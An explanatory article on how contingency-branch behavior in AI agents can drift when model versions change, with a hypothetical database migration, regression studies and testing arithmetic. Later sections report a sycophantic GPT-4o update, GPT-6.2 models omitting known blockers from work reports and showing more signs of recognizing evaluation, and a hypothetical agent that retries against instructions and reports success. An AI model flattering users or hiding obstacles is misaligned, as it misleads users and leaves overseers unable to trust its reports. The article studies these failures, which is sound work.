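# Drift of rarely triggered behaviors across AI model versions

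## What is a contingency branch, and what changes when the model does?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a database client or an email account, that let it act as well as write. Before an agent does something with serious consequences, the people responsible often want to approve its plan. A careful plan also covers what the agent must do if something goes wrong, and those parts may go unused for months. A contingency branch is a part of a plan that applies only if a stated condition, called its trigger, occurs.

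A company that runs an agent for a year or two will probably replace the agent's model at least once, and will often keep the written plan. The new model may do the everyday work as well as the old one, or better, and still behave differently in a branch that nobody has watched it enter. Drift means a change in behavior between two versions of a model, on the same inputs, that is larger than the variation between repeated runs of one version. The definition includes this threshold because even one version can give different answers to the same question.

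### Who proposes, who approves, who acts

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, called the general arrangement "open agency". He contrasted it with an older picture of advanced AI, in which a single system has its own goals, plans in private and acts on the world. In an open agency, people prompt generative models with a goal, and the models produce a range of competing plans, most of which are discarded. Independent evaluators help people compare the plans and select one. Agents with bounded tasks then carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while separate monitoring guides revisions. Drexler had large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but he thought the same pattern fitted travel booking.

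He added, to prevent a natural misreading, that the architecture describes roles without specifying which systems fill them. Large and very capable models could fill any or all of the roles. An organization can therefore put a new model into the acting role without changing its chart of roles.

Drexler also noted that downstream components must be able to interpret a plan as actions, and that people may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats". People read the plan before they approve it, and a model reads it when it is time to act. Drexler did not discuss what happens to an approved plan when a different model takes over the acting role, but the problem follows from his design.

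The executor is the particular model version that carries out the approved plan, together with its tools and settings. An approval is a decision to let a given executor carry out a given plan within stated limits. People often write down the plan and the limits carefully but mention the executor only briefly or not at all.

### A database on the move

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an agent to move its database to a new server. The agent moves customers over in stages while another process copies updates from the old server to the new one. The copy always runs a little behind, but if it falls far behind, customers on the new server see out-of-date records and may act on them.

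The plan therefore contains a branch. If the copy falls more than five minutes behind, the agent must stop, switch back to the old server and tell the engineer on call. It must not retry, because a second attempt made before anyone understands the delay could leave the two servers with conflicting records.

The agent does this job many times, on test systems and live ones, and the trigger occurs in about 1 run in 1,000. The engineers did not want to wait for it, so they ran 300 forced triggers with version A of the model, slowing the copying process on purpose in a test environment each time. Version A followed the branch correctly every time, and the company approved it. Some months later, the provider retired version A, and version B took over with the same plan.

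Only the figures in this story are unusual. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists models with their shutdown dates and suggested replacements, and according to Google, a request that names a retired Gemini model typically returns an error. Such an error makes the retirement noticeable, but a model can also change while its name keeps working.

### Names that stay and names that move

A model version is one fixed set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that a provider releases under its own identifier. A later release is a different version even if the product name stays the same. On May 28, 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API but kept the name.

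Developers choose a model by putting a name in each request, but the model behind some names can change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the most recent dated release of that model. The similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed identifier, and Anthropic ships any updated model under a new one. Google says its "stable" Gemini names usually don't change. It swaps the model behind its "latest" names at every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to the model behind chat-latest between June 24 and November 24, 2026, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

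The problem is older than agents. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, distinguished silent updates, where the model changes behind an unchanged name, from forced moves, where the provider withdraws a version and developers must adopt another. By then, OpenAI had already changed the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo twice. Providers now document their naming much better, and a team can usually keep a fixed version until its retirement date. In its *API Overview*, OpenAI tells developers to expect changes in behavior between snapshots and advises them to pin a version and run their own evaluations.

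A pinned model's behavior can still change. Anthropic says the weights stay constant for a given identifier, but the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen them, and the logic that picks each word from the model's probabilities can change. Anthropic calls the resulting differences minor and occasional. A larger change occurred at OpenAI on September 25, 2026, three days after the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, when the company fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded both models' understanding of images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised anyone who used image inputs to rerun their evaluations. That advice would have applied to an agent that read the copying delay from a screenshot of a dashboard.

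### What a new version can alter

A provider can change a model's weights through the long first stage of training on text, or through later training that shapes how the model follows instructions, uses tools and refuses requests. Later training can have a large effect. When Ma and colleagues compared five GPT-3.5 models, they suspected that a new training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, had caused a large and uneven shift between two of them.

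Changes to default settings are easier to overlook, because a request that leaves a setting out still works. Anthropic explains that on Claude Opus 4.8, a request that doesn't mention "thinking" runs without it, so the model answers without reasoning first. The same request to Claude Opus 5 runs with thinking on. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* covers a similar change in "effort", the setting for how deeply a model reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so the same request succeeds on both, but with different cost, speed and results. Setting the effort level explicitly helps but doesn't fully prevent changes in behavior, because Anthropic also recalibrated the levels between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.

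A new model version can also change where an instruction appears in the input. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, one of the company's interfaces puts top-level instructions after the rest of the input, starting with that generation. A contingency branch kept in that field would therefore move when a team upgraded, even if its wording stayed the same.

Habits can also change between versions. Claude Opus 5 delegates work to subagents (separate copies of a model with their own tasks) more readily than earlier models did. At high effort levels in a coding product, Anthropic saw Claude Fable 5.2 start subagents to review its work, which Claude Fable 5.1 had not done on the same tasks.

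The executor therefore has to include tools and settings as well as the model version. It can also include a second model. Anthropic lets developers pair an agent with an "advisor" model, and an agent that moves to Claude Fable 5.2 must use either Claude Fable 5.2 or its restricted twin, Claude Mythos 5.2, as its advisor, so upgrading one model can require upgrading the other. Developers can also have an older model take over a request that Claude Fable 5.2 declines, so a run may start under one executor and finish under another. The older model doesn't receive the earlier reasoning.

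### Four steps that can fail separately

To follow a contingency branch, an agent has to notice the evidence, judge that the condition holds, choose the prescribed action, and complete that action with a report. A new model version can fail at any one of these steps while still doing the others correctly.

The model has to detect the delay before it can respond. Suppose version A checks the copying process every minute, while version B checks every ten minutes or delegates the checking to a subagent that returns a one-line summary. Version B might miss a six-minute delay that it would otherwise have handled correctly.

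Two model versions may judge the same condition differently. Suppose the plan applies when the copy falls more than five minutes behind, and the delay reads 5 minutes 10 seconds, then 4 minutes 50 seconds. Version A may have acted on the first reading, while version B waits for the next one in case the first was a blip. Both interpretations are defensible, and the people who approved the plan may never have noticed that it allowed both. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, that a newer model may resolve ambiguous phrasing differently from its predecessor or follow some kinds of instruction more strictly.

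An agent can recognize the condition and still choose a different response. It might slow the incoming traffic and carry on, which a good engineer might also consider but the plan rules out. It might also ask before acting. OpenAI notes that when the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. At three in the morning, that could mean a long wait with customers on the wrong server. To counter this, OpenAI suggests a prompt that urges the model to persist until the task is complete, with exceptions for destructive actions and decisions that belong to the user. Even with those exceptions, the prompt fits poorly with a branch whose purpose is to stop.

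An agent can choose the right action and still fail in completing it. Badagi and colleagues note that the agent's choice of tool and the details it passes to that tool can fail independently, and they want test cases that distinguish the two failures. In the example, the agent might call the correct switch-back command but name the wrong database, or switch back properly but page last week's engineer. The ban on retrying also belongs to this step. It is an odd instruction because the agent has to keep obeying it after everything else is finished.

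A test that checks only the end state can pass even when the branch didn't run. Suppose version B fails to detect the delay, but the copy catches up by itself and the move ends well. Badagi and colleagues treat a right result reached by a wrong route as a false positive, and they would have testers inspect the sequence of actions as well as the outcome.

### A rare trigger and a rare failure

People who call a failure "rare" may mean that the trigger seldom occurs, or that the branch seldom fails once the trigger has occurred. The chance that a run ends in a failed branch is the product of the two:

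P(failed branch in a run) = P(trigger) × P(failure, given the trigger)

The last term is the probability of failure on demand. In the example, the trigger occurs in 1 run in 1,000. If version B fails in 1 of every 100 of those runs, the branch fails in 1 run in 100,000 overall. If version B fails in 1 of every 5, the branch fails in 1 run in 5,000.

These are very different levels of safety, but the company could hardly tell them apart through ordinary use. At 1,000 runs a year, it would see the trigger about once a year. It would expect a failure once a century in the better case and once every five years in the worse. Even in the worse case, the chance of no failure in the first year is about four in five.

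Forcing the trigger lets engineers test a rarely used branch many times. The 300 tests of version A ran the branch as often as 300,000 ordinary runs would have. But forced triggers help much less with finding rare failures. A set of 300 tests will usually miss a fault that appears once in 1,000 triggers, or one that needs a particular combination of circumstances, such as a delay that begins just as one engineer hands over to the next. If the engineers caused every delay by slowing the network, they also learned little about delays caused by a full disk.

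Forced triggers don't measure the opposite error, in which the agent carries out the branch when the trigger has not occurred. If version B did this in 1 ordinary run in 100, the company would get about ten needless switch-backs for every justified one. This would be a nuisance, but people would notice it within weeks, whereas a branch that fails to run when it should can go unnoticed for years.

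### What the 300 tests were evidence about

The company's approval rested on several judgments, only some of which depend on the model. The judgment that stopping and switching back is the right response to a long delay is about databases, and the judgment that the switch-back command works is about a tool. Both still hold with version B. The 300 tests showed that version A, with those tools and settings, noticed the delay, read the sentence as intended, and did what it required. Those results are evidence about the plan and version A together, and version B has now replaced version A.

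Ma and colleagues say that a language model with a specific prompt is, in a sense, equivalent to a model trained for one task, as in older machine learning. Nobody would assume that test results for one trained classifier held for another just because both did the same task. Badagi and colleagues call a prompt a behavioral specification and the model its interpreter, so changing the model replaces the interpreter even if the prompt stays the same. They also hold that a recovery path without its own test scenario remains unevaluated. By that standard, the branch is untested on version B's first day, however well version B performs elsewhere.

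That seems right as a rule for what to test, but somewhat too strict as a claim about what we know. Version B probably comes from the same provider, has had broadly similar training and is given the same sentence. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as a "drop-in upgrade" for Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests some similarity even though the same guide lists changed defaults. Three hundred clean tests of a closely related model are therefore some evidence about version B. The strength of that evidence depends on how much behavior usually changes from one version to the next, which researchers have measured.

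## How much does behavior change between model versions?

The best-known early measurement dates from 2023, when developers could still call two dated versions of GPT-4 side by side. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. Its most famous result, in the first draft, was that the March version of GPT-4 recognized 97.6% of 500 primes and the June version only 2.4%. The press soon reported those figures, for example in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The revised paper reports a fall from 84.0% to 51.1% for the same two versions.

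### A test with only one right answer

The figures differ because the researchers changed the questions. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the first draft were prime, so a model could have scored 100% by always answering yes. They ran the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". On their reading, neither version could test for primes, and only the default answer had changed.

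Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own. The June version called 98.7% of the 1,000 numbers composite, and since half of them were, it scored about 50%. (The paper prints 99.7%, but the two shares it adds, 49.9% and 48.8%, come to 98.7%.) The March version scored 84.0%, which is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since a model that always guessed "prime" would also have scored about 50%. The choice of composites probably explains most of the discrepancy. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, and the March version could tell from the last digit that an even number wasn't prime.

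The March version therefore had a modest skill that depended on writing out steps. It scored 84.0% when prompted to think step by step and 59.6% when prompted for a bare yes or no. The June version scored 51.1% and 51.0% on the same prompts. It had stopped writing out the steps, and its average answer to the step-by-step prompt had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. These scores don't show whether a differently worded prompt would have brought the steps back. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behavior, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt, and they expect later training to change behavior much more than capability. They concede that this is little comfort to a developer whose application has stopped working.

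The company with the database could repeat the first draft's mistake, because switching back was the right response to all 300 of its forced triggers. If version B did badly on the same tests, the engineers wouldn't know whether it had trouble recognizing a long delay or had become more inclined to wait. To find out, they would need some runs without the trigger, and probably a second wording of the branch.

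### Negative flips and their denominators

A change in average score is the share of items gained minus the share lost, so the average can stay the same even if a tenth of the answers broke and another tenth got fixed. To see the losses separately, researchers count negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The measure came from work on image classifiers, where *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) found that the rate of negative flips was often about as large as the gain in accuracy.

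Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) applied the measure to language models in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on tasks such as spotting paraphrases, then retrained it, changing only the random seed. On four of the tasks, average accuracy changed by less than one point, but between 2.3% and 4.2% of the test items went from right to wrong. When they moved to a larger BERT model on a task about duplicate questions, accuracy rose by 0.35 points, while the share of items that went from right to wrong was about eight times as large, at 2.8%.

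Xie and colleagues divide the number of flips by all the items in the test, while Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items that the old version got right. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 277 of 3,000 questions on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, flipped from right to wrong. That is 9.2% of the exam but 29.1% of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. Across five updates and six benchmarks, Sheng and Lu's rates ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. The highest came from a Mistral model on competition mathematics, where the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems its predecessor had solved, even though its average score rose by 1.8 points.

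The second denominator is more useful for an approval, because the approver wants to know how likely the new version is to fail at something the old version could do. In the database example, the two denominators are the same because version A passed all its tests.

In a third study, *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models apply the same written instructions, which is roughly what happens to a contingency branch. The models graded how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and human graders supplied the right answers. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini gave a regression rate of 28.0%. That rate fits the accuracy figures if it is a share of all judgments, which would mean that GPT-5 Mini got wrong almost half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right. The paper describes it as a share of the older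 model's correct judgments, but that can't be right. GPT-4o Mini was correct about 58% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct answers would lower accuracy by at most 16 points, and accuracy fell by about 21.

| Upgrade and task | Change in score (points) | Flips as a share of all items | Flips as a share of items the old version got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base to BERT-large, duplicate questions (Xie and colleagues) | +0.35 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
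| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, MMLU-Pro (Sheng and Lu) | −0.6 | 9.2% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, grading passages (Yu and colleagues) | about −21 | 28.0% | about 48% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, grading passages (Yu and colleagues) | less than +1 | 2.3% | about 5% |

The last two rows use the same instructions, so the size of the change depends on the upgrade. It also depends on the instructions. When Yu and colleagues replaced the short grading prompt with a detailed rubric, regressions fell from 28.0% to 11.5% for the GPT upgrade but rose from 4.8% to 11.5% for the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues had seen something similar with an update to GPT-3.5 in 2023. Accuracy at spotting toxic comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a bare instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt included two worked examples. A team therefore can't take a published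 figure for how much a model changed and apply it to its own upgrade.

*MUSCLE* (2024) shows that developers can train a new model to flip up to 40% less often. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that predict which items will flip, but none worked everywhere.

### Some flips are luck

Most of these counts rest on one answer per item from each model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 80% of runs. Two runs would have a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of giving a right answer followed by a wrong one, which would look like a negative flip even though the model hadn't changed. Single runs can also miss real declines. If accuracy on an item falls from 100% to 60% in a new version, one run still has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and hiding the drop.

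Setting a model to always choose its most probable next word reduces this noise, and several of the studies did so. Yu and colleagues also reran the Gemini models three times and found that average scores varied by less than 0.1 points. A stable average can still hide changes on individual items, which is the reason for counting flips. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence that many flips are real. They found that 10.9% of individual predictions regressed across updates. They also ran items 20 times each, and 63.8% of the regressions fell on items where all 20 runs gave the same answer.

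A reliable regression is a drop in an item's success rate that repeated runs show to be more than chance. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) looks for such changes with a method from clinical psychology, where researchers use it to check whether a patient's scores before and after therapy differ by more than the test's error. Cacioli ran 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each on two pairs of small open models: Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3.

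Llama's average score rose by 1.6 points, but the newer version did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen's average rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of the questions reliably better and 12.7% reliably worse. Most questions showed no reliable change in either pair of versions, often because the models always got them right or always got them wrong. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and Qwen 3 in law, and the questions that changed in one family had almost no relation to those that changed in the other.

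Cacioli then compared the Llama pair using a single run per model. This comparison missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%), and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged (25%) were not reliable. The abstract describes that 25% as a share of all unchanged questions, but that share would be only about 5%. The single runs used a different sampling setting from the repeated ones, which may explain some of the mismatch.

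The smaller changes in this study deserve some doubt. It counted differences as small as two correct answers in ten as reliable, but if a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of ten runs will differ by two or more about half the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Most of the reported changes were much larger, with a median shift of five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen, so the overall finding of large changes in both directions is probably right. The exact shares are less certain, because when Cacioli shuffled the version labels as a check, the number of Qwen questions that got worse was no higher than shuffling could produce.

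### Three versions of GPT, 50 runs each

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, applied the idea to commercial models, with five times as many runs. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test items: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Each model answered each item 50 times between July 30 and August 13, 2026, for a total of 135,000 answers. The requests sent to each model differed only in the model name.

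For every item and every upgrade, this gives two counts, such as 48 correct out of 50 for the old version and 30 out of 50 for the new one. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least that large if both versions had the same success rate. Across hundreds of items, some of these probabilities will be small by chance, so Xu and Wu applied the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the items it flags. They also required a shift of at least 20 percentage points, to exclude real but small changes.

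An item counted as practically equivalent if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely within 20 points of zero. All other items counted as inconclusive.

To check the procedure, the researchers pooled the 100 answers that two versions gave to each item, randomly split them into two sets of 50, and reran the analysis. They did this 1,000 times. Any "reliable" change between the two sets would be false, since both came from the same pool. In each of the nine comparisons, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no such changes, a much cleaner result than Cacioli's.

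| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed | Practically equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
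| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

Every row contains both improvements and regressions. In the third row, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher on average than GPT-5.4 at following instructions, but it was reliably worse on 25 of the 300 prompts, each by at least 20 points, and reliably better on 34. A team that looked only at the average would have missed these regressions. In the six rows where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items regressed.

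Changes can also reverse. On the mathematics test, 23 of the 100 problems changed reliably at the first upgrade and 24 at the second, but only 15 differed between the first version, GPT-5.4, and the third, Sol. A team therefore can't simply add the results of two successive reviews to find out what a direct upgrade would change.

Xu and Wu's archive also shows that single runs are unreliable for detecting regressions. For each item and model, they drew one of the 50 runs at random and counted the flips. Only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions in the nine comparisons appeared as negative flips. Another 105 appeared as no change, and 10 appeared as improvements. The single runs contained 175 negative flips, so about half of those were reliable regressions. Most of the rest were on items that were inconclusive even after 50 runs.

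### A wrong answer or a wrong format

Surface formatting accounts for almost all of the 3.9-point loss on IFBench between GPT-5.5 and Sol. That loss was measured with strict scoring, which checks each response exactly as the model wrote it. IFBench's other official method, loose scoring, applies a fixed set of clean-ups to surface formatting before running the same checks, and under it Sol scored only 0.04 points lower than GPT-5.5.

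Xu and Wu also sorted the responses by type, and the counts support the same conclusion. Out of 15,000 responses from each model, the number of wrong ones rose only from 4,528 to 4,534, while format failures rose from 771 to 1,352. Sol followed the substance of the instructions about as well as its predecessor but was worse at matching the exact format required.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4's code was directly executable less often in June than in March. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the newer version was adding explanatory text around the code, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. They thought it unfair to count the extra text as a decline, which seems right as a judgment about capability. But extra text can stop a program that reads the output, just as a wrong answer would, which is why Xu and Wu treat strict scoring as primary.

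The right scoring standard can differ between lines of a contingency branch. Loose scoring suits the report at the end of the branch, because the engineer on call will understand a message with an odd heading. The switch-back command needs strict scoring because it has to be exact. The 0.04 points do not establish that Sol's behavior was unchanged apart from formatting. That number is an average, and Xu and Wu classified individual items only under strict scoring, so gains and losses may cancel out in it, as they do everywhere else.

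### From test questions to branches

The regression rates in these studies are not estimates of the chance that a given branch has broken. Xu and Wu wanted items on which change would be visible, so they tried eleven benchmarks and kept three on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They dropped MMLU-Pro because only 2 of the 30 questions they tried got mixed results from any of the three GPT models, and they dropped GPQA Diamond and IFEval for the same reason. The share of reliable regressions would probably be lower on tasks that models nearly always get right, and a branch that version A followed 300 times out of 300 looks more like one of those tasks.

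The 20-point threshold, by contrast, can hide changes that matter. Under Xu and Wu's method, an item that went from 50 correct answers out of 50 to 47 out of 50 would count as "practically equivalent". That is sensible for an exam question, but the same drop in the database branch would mean a probability of failure on demand of about 6%, where the company had previously seen no failures. The engineers would want to know about that. Finding a change of that size takes a test plan built around that branch and many more runs.

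The tasks also differ greatly from an agent's work. Almost all the studies used public questions with known answers, and newer models may have been trained on some of them. Xu and Wu sent each item as a single request and collected a single reply. Their models had no tools and no earlier steps to track, and they received all the relevant information at the start. Of the four steps in following a branch, this kind of test covers judging a condition and choosing a response fairly well. It barely covers noticing, because the model can learn from the question what to attend to. None of the 900 items requires a model to watch a reading for hours and stop when it passes a limit.

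## Do rare cases drift more, and are they checked less?

Each of Xu and Wu's 900 test items counts once, regardless of how often its situation comes up in real life. The company with the database is worried about a situation that comes up in 1 run in 1,000, for two reasons. A new model might be more likely to change its behavior in unusual situations than in everyday ones, and people might be less likely to notice when it does. Either could be true without the other. For example, a rarely triggered branch might change no more than everyday behavior does and still stay broken for years, because people notice and fix everyday mistakes but may miss rare ones.

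The claim about noticing is easier to settle, since much of it is arithmetic.

### What 200 ordinary runs would reveal

Suppose the engineers try version B on 200 ordinary database moves before they rely on it. Each run has a 99.9% chance of finishing without the trigger, so the chance that all 200 do is 0.999^200, or about 82%. In that case, the engineers would learn nothing about the branch.

If the trigger does occur, version B still has to fail for the trial to reveal a fault. If it fails the branch one time in five, the chance that 200 runs include a failed branch is only about 4%. In general, if p is the chance of the trigger in a run, q is the probability of failure on demand, and n is the number of runs, then

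P(at least one failed branch) = 1 − (1 − p × q)^n

| Ordinary runs | Chance of seeing the trigger at least once | Chance of a failed branch, if B fails 1 time in 5 | Chance of a failed branch, if B fails 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 18% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 45% | 3% |
| 15,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 14% |

At 1,000 runs a year, 15,000 runs would take 15 years, and the provider would probably retire version B long before then. Deliberately triggering the behavior 14 times would give the same 95% chance of exposing a fault that appears one time in five.

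A trial without failures should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion of the branch. Suppose the engineers initially see a 10% chance that version B fails on the branch one time in five and a 90% chance that it always follows the branch. After 200 runs with no failures on the branch, Bayes' rule lowers the 10% to 9.6%.

The real chances of catching a fault are probably lower than those in the table. The table's figures are based on the trigger occurring as often in the trial as in live work, but a quiet test network may produce fewer long delays. They also depend on someone recognizing a failed branch, even when the copy catches up by itself and the move ends well.

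### Checks that weight cases by frequency

A team can also judge a new model by its average score, a live comparison with the old model, or user feedback. All three tend to weight a case roughly in proportion to how often it comes up.

The overall success rate in ordinary use is the average of the success rates for each kind of run, weighted by that kind's share of all runs. Suppose version A completes 97% of ordinary runs and always follows the branch, while version B completes 98% of ordinary runs and never follows the branch. The average still rises from 97.0% to 97.9%, because losing the branch completely lowers it by only a tenth of a point, less than the gain from ordinary runs.

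A fixed test set built from a random sample of the team's own logs has the same weakness, because a sample of 500 runs would probably not contain the trigger. A team that writes its test cases by hand can give the branch as much weight as it likes, but it will miss any case that nobody thought to write, even a common one.

In a live comparison, often called an A/B test, the team sends some of the real work to the new version and the rest to the old one. The team can compare how the two versions handle the branch only if the trigger occurs in both versions' runs. If the company split a year's 1,000 runs evenly between version A and version B, the chance of that would be about 15%. Even then, the engineers would probably have only one or two examples from each version.

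User feedback also depends on frequency, but it depends on what people notice and whether they mind as well, so it could be actively misleading about the database branch. A model that correctly stops the move and wakes the engineer at three in the morning is annoying. If another model ignored the branch and got lucky, the move would finish and the engineer would sleep through the night. If the company collected ratings after each run, the model that ignored the branch might well get better ones.

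### The GPT-4o update that passed its checks

Something similar happened at a much larger scale in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

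Before the release, OpenAI ran safety evaluations on the update and tested it on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results on those questions generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model. It judged that test by aggregate measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

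No release test measured sycophancy. People at the company had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. The company relied on the good numbers instead of these impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

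The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had therefore both trained and tested the model partly on whether people liked its answers, and a test like that is unlikely to expose an overly agreeable model.

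Sycophancy, however, was common enough that two days of monitoring after the full release made the problem clear. ChatGPT's large user base also helped. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If each of them had only one conversation a week, a situation that arises in 1 conversation in 1,000 would occur 500,000 times a week, whereas the company with the database sees its trigger about once a year.

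Some rare cases get close attention before a release. For models that might be at the frontier, OpenAI checks whether they could help cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Requests for help with biological weapons are presumably a tiny share of what people ask ChatGPT, yet in early 2025 they had a more formal place in the release process than flattery did. Checks that rely on ordinary use rarely cover rare cases, as the arithmetic shows, but someone who designs a test for a particular case can run it as often as they like. The database company's provider doesn't know that its branch exists, so the branch will go untested unless the company tests it.

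After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat behavior problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

### A regression with its own test

In a more recent release, a dedicated test caught a problem with how models report on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new model for the hardest projects and Sol as the more efficient one for everyday work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarizes the main findings of the accompanying safety report. Both models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example,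 a model might hand over a finished summary without mentioning that one of the files it needed was missing.

OpenAI could report the regression because it had measured this kind of omission separately. Its safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a page on such omissions, headed "Blocker Deception".

Mowshowitz was less reassured by the steady scores on the other tests. He thought evaluations were likely to become more misleading as models improve, so a similar score may mean that alignment is getting worse. The safety report gives some support for that concern, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated.

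In the database example, an omission of this kind would itself be a failure, because the branch requires the agent to tell the engineer on call about the delay. It would also remove one of the ways the company could learn about other failures. Suppose version B meets a long delay, retries against instructions, succeeds, and reports that the move is complete. Unless something other than the agent records the delay, the engineers won't know that the trigger occurred and will have no reason to look at what the agent did. A model that reports fewer obstacles therefore makes rare events look rarer than they are.

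### Exceptions are error-prone within a single version

There is less evidence on whether unusual cases change more between versions. Several benchmarks test how well models handle exceptions, which are relevant here because a contingency branch is an exception to the normal plan.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, gave 12 models 107 scenarios that posed professional dilemmas in medicine, law, finance and national security. Of these, 80 tested a profession's default rule and 24 tested a recognized exception. Doctors, for example, normally have to be open with patients, but they may withhold information that would cause a patient serious harm. The models answered each scenario ten times. Three of them also judged the answers by comparing each recommended action with the professional rule.

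The models scored 95.9% on average. In the exception scenarios, 3.5% of the relevant responses followed the default rule when the exception applied, and 1.3% applied an exception whose conditions had not been met. Scores were 2.5 points lower for exceptions than for default rules, but this gap isn't robust. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi built the scenarios from ten templates, and leaving out just one could widen the gap to 5.7 points or turn it into a 1.2-point advantage for exceptions.

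Cases close to the boundary of an exception scored only 86.7%. This result is suggestive because these cases resemble a copying delay that hovers around five minutes. But part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, because the judges were told that boundary cases would normally receive half marks.

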